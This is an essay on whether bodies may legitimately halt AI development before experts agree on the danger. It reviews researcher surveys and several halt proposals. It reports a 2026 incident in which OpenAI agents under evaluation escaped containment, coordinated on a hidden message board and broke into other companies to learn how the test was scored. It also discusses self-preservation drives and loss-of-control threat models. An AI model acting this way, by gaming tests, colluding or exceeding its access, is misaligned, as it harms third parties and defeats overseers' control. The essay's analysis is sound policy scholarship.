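# Legitimacy of Precautionary Halts to AI When the Danger Is Scientifically Contested

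## The question and the disagreement among AI experts

A precautionary halt to artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding order to stop or sharply reduce work on advanced AI before scientists agree that the work is dangerous. Several recent proposals would give a global body the authority to impose one, mostly by restricting compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The proposals are motivated by the worry that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and then kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some eminent researchers share that worry, while others consider it nearly baseless.

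If such a body existed and had to vote on stopping the largest training runs, its expert witnesses would contradict each other. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes it is effectively zero. A halt would delay useful technology for years without preventing any catastrophe if LeCun is right, but letting the training runs continue could kill everyone if Yampolskiy is right.

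A halt is any binding order of this kind, whether it lasts three months or has no end date. A pause that a company imposes on itself is not a halt, because it binds nobody else. The halting body is the institution with authority to order, review and lift a halt. Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Legitimacy can mean an institution's right to make binding decisions, or people's belief that it has that right. A body that orders halts to AI could be widely trusted and still have no right to close a laboratory in a country that never accepted its authority. Legitimacy here means the right, and the questions at issue are how much evidence a halting body must have before it acts, who must produce that evidence, who may check it, and how long an order may rest on it.

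### What AI researchers believe

The best-known attempt to measure the disagreement is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published at leading AI venues. The team asked every respondent to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10%.

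Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. That share was 41% for the version that added a limit of a hundred years, and 51% for the version that named human inability to control AI as the cause.

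That last figure is odd. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the narrower question drew higher answers. Different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap may be chance. Even so, the spread from 38% to 51% shows how much the result depends on the wording, so it should not be read as a measurement with a known margin of error.

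Sixty-eight per cent of these respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among the 671 who were asked about other people's concerns about future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

In June and July 2024, a University College London (UCL) team surveyed researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Rather than asking for forecasts, the team asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named something the team classed as existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). Asked about the balance of benefits and risks, 87% thought that the benefits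 outweighed the risks or roughly equalled them. Even so, Tech Brew (2025) reported from the same survey that four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

The 3% and the 38% come from different questions, so both can be right. A researcher can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

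The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). As a rough check, adding the published figures for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk gives at most about 10%, since one answer could carry up to three codes. The UCL team's main finding, that few AI researchers in mid-2024 put losing control of AI at the top of their list, holds even on this generous count.

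People who work professionally on existential risk answer very differently. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in that field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Several respondents distinguished between the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they did not consider necessarily bad.

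The 2023 and 2024 surveys are good evidence that the field was split at the time, but only weak evidence of where it stands now. Grace and colleagues' respondents answered within a year of ChatGPT's launch. As Tech Brew pointed out at the time, the UCL team finished its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Neither survey's respondents had seen AI agents complete days of skilled software work without help.

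### Why the numbers differ so much

Part of the spread comes from whom the pollster asks. People who conclude that AI may kill everyone tend to work on preventing it, so a summit on existential risk gathers people who already hold that view. Similarly, people who expect AI to do mostly good have more reason to spend a career building it, though critics of the "doomers" mention this less. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise that asked several kinds of forecaster how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The groups were small, and the 95% interval for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

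The survey's framing also matters. Grace and colleagues invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich read the questions and declined, saying that many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint, and add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their paper is hardly neutral either, since it calls such risks "speculative" and offers the 3% as a corrective.

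In the 2023 survey, experts' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which AI would reach a given probability of outperforming people at every task, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but the first put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. If experts' answers about when machines will match human workers are this unstable, their probabilities for extinction deserve no more trust.

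Most people invited to these surveys never reply. The 2,778 respondents in 2023 were about 14% of those invited, and Field heard back from 10%. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7.6% opened the questionnaire, and analyzed 4,260 responses, just over 4% of those contacted. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if those who decline think like those who reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. But comparing groups cannot detect people who, like Dietterich, declined because of their opinion of the questions.

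If every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the true share of researchers giving 10% or more was about 5%. If all of them would have put it at 10% or more, the true share was above 90%. Both extremes are absurd, but ruling them out takes common sense about who answers surveys, because the data alone are consistent with either.

A halting body could still learn from this evidence that serious concern about catastrophe is common among people who build AI, and so is doubt about it. It would be wrong to call the danger a fringe belief or to claim a consensus. But the body cannot treat an estimate of 5% or 25% as a measured hazard, the way an aviation regulator treats a failure rate. Economists call a situation with known possible outcomes but no well-founded probabilities Knightian uncertainty, and it strongly affects what precaution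 permits.

### Disagreements about facts, models and values

Experts who give different numbers may be disagreeing about different things. Some of their disagreement is factual, mainly about how capable AI is and how soon it will be much more capable. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Whether the capability arrives will eventually settle this kind of dispute. This dispute has changed considerably since Field's paper appeared in January 2025. By July 2026, according to the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the leading companies believed they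 could be close to automating AI research.

Experts disagree more deeply about how a very capable system would behave. Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe was overblown, and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving machine. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might be beyond control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation by itself. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that self-preservation drives would appear. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave the claim that we can always turn AIs off an average of 1.29, and academics gave it 2.93.

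Field's least worried respondents were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence. This is the argument that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The argument is central to the case for catastrophic risk, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which does not match the paper's table.) Field suggests that better explanation might narrow the gap between the two camps.

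That may be too hopeful. Causation could run the other way, since people who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The sample contained only ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme.

There may be no good model for some questions, such as how recursive self-improvement would turn out. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the outcome, although AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement. If that is right, a body deciding whether to halt AI development could not yet get a scientific prediction of the outcome.

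The remaining disagreement is about values. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. Some of those who chose faster progress may have had factual reasons, such as a belief that slowing down would let worse actors take the lead. But two people can agree on the 5% and on everything else a scientist could tell them, and still disagree about whether what AI might cure or create justifies a 5% chance of losing everyone. Field's respondents were similarly divided over when to build AGI, with 23% saying as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never.

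So expert agreement would settle only part of what a halting body must decide. More evidence can settle when a capability arrives, and careful experiments may narrow the dispute over tools and agents. But expertise in machine learning gives researchers no more say than anyone else in how much danger humanity should accept, and for whose benefit. A body that presented its answer to that question as a scientific finding would be claiming an authority that science cannot give it.

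### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some thirty countries, called the problem of when to act on AI risks the "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition. AI capabilities can advance quickly, and there may be little evidence about a new risk until the risk is close. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be unprepared, or protection may no longer be possible.

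Governments often have to decide whether to restrict a new technology while scientists still disagree about its dangers. The problem is worse for AI because regulators may not be able to learn from early harm, as they usually can with a drug or a pesticide. Injuries to a few hundred patients can justify withdrawing a drug, which protects everyone else. If the danger is extinction, conclusive evidence would arrive only with the extinction itself, too late to act on. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" from the development of AI smarter than people. The essay's full title adds that we won't know the answers "until it's too late".

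The other feature is that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports on a 2026 survey of national security practitioners that closed before that year's worst incidents. Some respondents warned that officials are badly placed to tell hype from technical reality and may rely too heavily on what the industry tells them. Companies have reason to play down the danger if they want to keep training, and to exaggerate it if they want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

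*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would yield many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that their beliefs should converge as the risks become more apparent. That is probably true, but it leaves the dilemma in place, because waiting for experts to agree means waiting for the danger to appear. A halting body might reasonably wait if the danger will first appear in a smaller, survivable form, but waiting would be fatal if AI can go from seemingly safe to uncontrollable with nothing in between. Experts also disagree about whether such a warning would come.

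The dilemma supports early action less strongly than its use in debate sometimes implies. It describes two possible mistakes but does not establish which is more likely or which is worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can fully accept the dilemma and still oppose a halt.

### What changed in 2026

Many people took an incident in July 2026 for such a warning. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the break-ins as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test.

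METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published more detail in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

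The episode bears directly on the dispute over tools and agents. Nobody had told these systems to attack another company. They cooperated to do it in pursuit of a goal their makers had given them, which is close to what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. It is now harder to maintain that AI systems simply do as they are told. But the agents were only trying to understand a test better, and people found out and stopped them. A sceptic can fairly call this a containment failure of the kind that competent engineering and the threat of damages would prevent. California argued roughly this when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The July episode showed that loss of control on a small scale is real, but how that could lead to extinction is as contested as before.

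It did change behaviour. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, said that the company had to pause its own model training and that the industry might need to pace development so that society could adapt. By the end of the month, staff at the leading AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by September. It is more modest than the headlines suggested. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They do not ask anyone to use those tools yet, or claim to have shown that catastrophe is likely.

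The warnings grew blunter in September. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, saying the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The next day, Chivers (2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* on a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond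 anyone's control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that a loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

These people see unreleased systems first-hand, so their testimony carries more weight than any survey of conference authors. But they are few and self-selected, and most of their testimony is judgement that outsiders cannot check.

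The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also issued a warning the same month. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks, and told it not to prescribe policy. The panel could therefore inform a body that decides whether to halt AI, but it has no power to order a halt itself.

Opinion among researchers at large may also have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Three years earlier, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had preferred slower progress. The comparison is weak evidence of a shift, because Sandle's account is second-hand and the figure means little without the survey's sample, wording and response rate. Given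 the experience of 2023, a difference of fifteen or twenty points between two differently worded questions is not surprising.

Many people remain unpersuaded, for different reasons. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues argued that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and that policymakers should attend to harms that already concern the public. Their objection is about the danger itself, although their data date from 2024. The Trump administration objects on other grounds. Axios quotes a Treasury official as saying in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause". China called the campaign for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The administration doubts that China would comply, and China doubts American motives. Neither objection depends on AI being safe, so better science about AI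 would not be enough to answer them.

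## Proposals to halt AI and the evidence each would require

Anyone who wants to let an institution halt AI before experts agree on the danger has to decide what that institution may do while they disagree. The main proposals differ over what a halt would stop, what evidence would trigger it, who would judge that evidence, who could challenge the judgement, and what would end the halt. Most explain in detail what would be stopped but are vague about how the decision could be challenged or the halt ended.

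Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early design for a halt in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. An international institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The design also included an emergency stop. Because the moratorium was the default, nobody would have to prove a danger before imposing it.

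### Buterin's switch for the world's AI chips

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) asked what regulation to support if AI risk is high and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, is perhaps five years away. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, is wary of central authority and would rather start with liability, so that people harmed by AI could sue. As a fallback in case liability is too weak, he proposes being able to halt AI by cutting the world's available compute by about 90% to 99% for one to two years, to give humanity more time to prepare.

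Manufacturers would build a secure chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so a body could not keep a favoured army's or company's machines running while everyone else's stopped. Consumer computers would be exempt, which is partly why the target is not 100%.

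Hardware without signatures cannot run anything, so this halt would shut down most of the AI services that people and businesses already use, as well as training. But it would not cover industrial chips sold before the scheme began.

Buterin would use the switch on "warning signs" that near-superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. The essay does not define a warning sign, and people could argue for months about whether the break-ins of July 2026 were one. The definition might matter less than the voting rule. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by not signing. The evidence required is therefore whatever would persuade the most cautious of the three to withhold its signature. A budget crisis or a cyberattack that kept one body from signing would also cause a halt, even with no evidence about AI.

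The design gives nobody a right to challenge the bodies' judgement. The machines would stay off until all three bodies signed again, even if that took more than two years. Buterin sees the switch as a stopgap, arguing that whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop can probably do five years later. The bodies could still maintain a halt after it had stopped being useful.

Buterin's choice of international bodies as judges is also a little surprising, because elsewhere in the essay he blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. These bodies could misread the evidence about AI in the same way, and with an all-or-nothing switch their mistake would affect every country at once.

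### A treaty with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has produced a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. According to the paper, a halt might have to last for decades.

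The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing AI.

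The proposal would enforce the ban by requiring anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress, because 16 H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach the banned level, or four years at 50% utilisation, the figure Scher and colleagues use for their cost estimates.

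Capping compute is not enough, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run permitted three years into a halt could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the halt began. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips.

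The draft treaty requires no scientific finding before its measures apply. The ban begins when the treaty takes effect, and the preamble treats the danger as established. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They also put the burden of proof on developers. Under the draft, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", whatever the developers say their aim was.

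Evidence does matter for decisions made under the treaty. A technical body could pause a permitted training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it thought the run was safe to continue. The body's director-general could also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. Such a change is a provisional measure, a restriction adopted while the evidence is incomplete, and one of the few measures in these proposals that expire unless renewed.

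The draft also allows military action. A member state could sabotage or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed, if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was building superintelligence or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker would publish its reasons, and the Executive Council would review the attack, but only afterward. The draft does not define credible evidence, and each state would judge it alone before acting.

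The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in person, so either country could prevent a run from starting in any member state. But either could also veto an order to pause a run that had begun to look dangerous, including one of its own, so the draft protects much less well against danger that appears during a run than against danger suspected beforehand.

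Only member states can use the dispute procedure. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the dispute, the Executive Council decides. Assuming that a finding of violation needs the consent of both the United States and China, neither could lose a case against its will. A company or university that thought the technical body had misread the evidence would have to persuade its own government to complain.

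The treaty would last indefinitely. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could adopt amendments. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The treaty's articles on revision and duration do not include these conditions. A country could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and would remain open to attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

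The draft treaty mostly leaves the use of existing models alone because, in August 2025, using them did not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption now looks outdated. Scher and colleagues said that AI able to automate much of AI research would require controls on use as well as training, and that those controls would be more invasive. A year later, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If so, a treaty signed now would have to stop much more than this draft does.

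The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Here too, evidence is needed only to lift the ban. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how broad the consensus must be, who would measure it or who could dispute the measurement.

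The proposal's second condition is public support, so scientists alone would not decide what risk is acceptable. But a global ban affects everyone, and polls on the subject cover few countries. A body imposing the ban would need to know whether the support of Americans and Britons was enough, or whether Indians and Nigerians also had to agree.

### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's draft bill

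Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wants AI to slow down but not stop. The September essay cites as evidence the acceleration since the summer and the July break-ins, which Amodei sees as a warning about what more capable agents could do. Amodei forecasts that such agents, if they were as badly aligned as OpenAI's, might within six to twelve months be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from an interested party, though Anthropic would also have to slow down.

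*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for the United States. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and pace the most advanced development more generally. The government could block risky training. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely.

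The speed limit is the most novel element. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, drawing on a Reuters report, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. This amounts to a short halt to one use of the model. It would require no evidence of danger, because a jump in capability would trigger it and it would end after a set time.

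A waiting period triggered when a new model is much stronger than earlier ones would avoid much of the dispute among experts, who can test for a difference in strength but not for whether a model will end the world. Somebody would still have to decide how much stronger counts, and a company might release many small improvements to stay below that threshold. The companies' own evaluators are the obvious people to watch for this. It is also unclear what happens if they find something alarming just before the period ends. The waiting period gives people time to look for evidence, but an order to keep the model out of use would need its own threshold and someone to decide whether it had been met.

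Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version. According to Parekh, it waits 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Both delays put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in a fast-moving industry, but it can end them whenever it likes.

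Anthropic has been more specific about evidence in its lobbying. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that government be able to stop or discourage companies from deploying models that carry "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". By October the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much higher threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told Politico the draft included "sensible policies".

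Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. The draft is clearer than any of the other proposals about who can challenge the evidence. Separate parties would identify the danger, request the halt and order it, and a developer could presumably contest the case in court.

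But the companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Tech Times UK rightly points out the potential conflict of interest. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is the same either way.

The larger problem is the word "imminent". In September, Amodei feared a disaster six to twelve months away. A judge might well decide that a harm which needs another year of technical progress is not imminent, and refuse to act. The July break-ins might not have qualified either, since by Amodei's account they hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The bill would suit a model about to help somebody release a virus, but it would do little about loss of control, the contested danger that motivates most proposals for a halt. By the time anyone could prove to a court that a loss of control was imminent, it might be too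 late for a court order to help. Amodei's November plan partly fills this gap by extending the blocking power to training, so the government could act earlier.

### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* had asked only for tools that could slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. It also called on them to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The letter does not explain how to compare the two.

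*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A national power to block models could develop faster than an international one, but it would not apply to laboratories in other countries.

President Trump has rejected international governance of AI, but his administration has cooperated on narrower matters. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to putting independent evaluators inside companies. The hotline could give both governments some of the shared evidence they would need before agreeing to stop a training run.

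Britain has been more ambitious. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but those four headings do not include a power to halt it. Twenty-two countries have also issued a declaration, and the United Nations Security Council has heard a briefing, but neither obliges anyone to shut down an AI system.

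Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

Anthropic's draft bill gives critics some grounds for the charge, because the company was proposing the conditions under which the government could block its own products. Those conditions were demanding, companies could pay their assessors, and the bill would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. This doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can be right about a risk and still write rules that suit itself. But it is a good reason not to let companies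 set the threshold or choose the evaluators.

### How a halt could end

Governments are more likely to accept a halt if they know how it can end. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* is mostly about this problem. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used for training, and asks what should have to happen before they raise the cap. The eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, offer little help. None sets out criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose, and their exit terms mostly cover members who want to leave early.

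A good exit condition would track the real danger, even while companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to prevent it from being met. It would also leave governments some freedom to change their minds, be easy to verify, and preferably have worked before. Finke ranks these qualities in that order. The options tend to do well on some of them and poorly on others.

An expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed when the date arrives. Developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the time preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. A halt with no exit condition, by contrast, may continue after the danger has gone.

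Many treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so the withdrawing state judges its own evidence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this way in 2003, and the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal.

The members might instead wait for a period without AI accidents or attacks. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the wait could be long. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. More importantly, good behaviour by the weaker models that the cap permits is weak evidence of how the stronger ones it forbids would behave. Alternatively, the members could lift some limits once governments have set up a joint AI project, but any country whose participation the project needed could prolong the halt by refusing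 to join.

Finke expects progress in preparedness to track the danger best. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. But somebody has to decide when the world is prepared, and the natural candidate is a council of AI safety experts.

The members could ask the council for one overall forecast, such as the probability that AI will cause human extinction within 25 years, both with the agreement and without it. They would end the agreement once doing so no longer made extinction much more likely. (The paper states this test backwards, ending the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it in place, which must be a slip.)

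Governments might well reject the council's answer. They may weigh the dangers differently. For example, one government may worry mainly about mass unemployment while the council concentrates on rogue AI. They may also want more or less caution than the council does. In both cases they would see the council's estimate as a limit on their sovereignty, and Finke thinks that states that foresee this would be less likely to join.

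A more basic difficulty is that whoever appointed the council could strongly influence its answer through the choice of members. In the 2022 forecasting exercise, the median specialist in existential risk thought extinction from AI more than ten times as likely as the median superforecaster did. A government that disliked the council's answer could fairly object that a different choice of members might have produced a different one.

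The council might do better to ask narrower questions, which Finke compares to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or identify all the internal concepts that explain what it does. They might also have to build a capable system that resists determined efforts to make it misbehave.

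That last test is the most practical, but its history is discouraging. In one trial, testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful content out of a model. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. In a later challenge open to a wider group, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have ended the halt on evidence that the open challenge later contradicted.

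Finke does not recommend any of these conditions outright. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is this short because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, and members would want time to respond if an outsider started building one.

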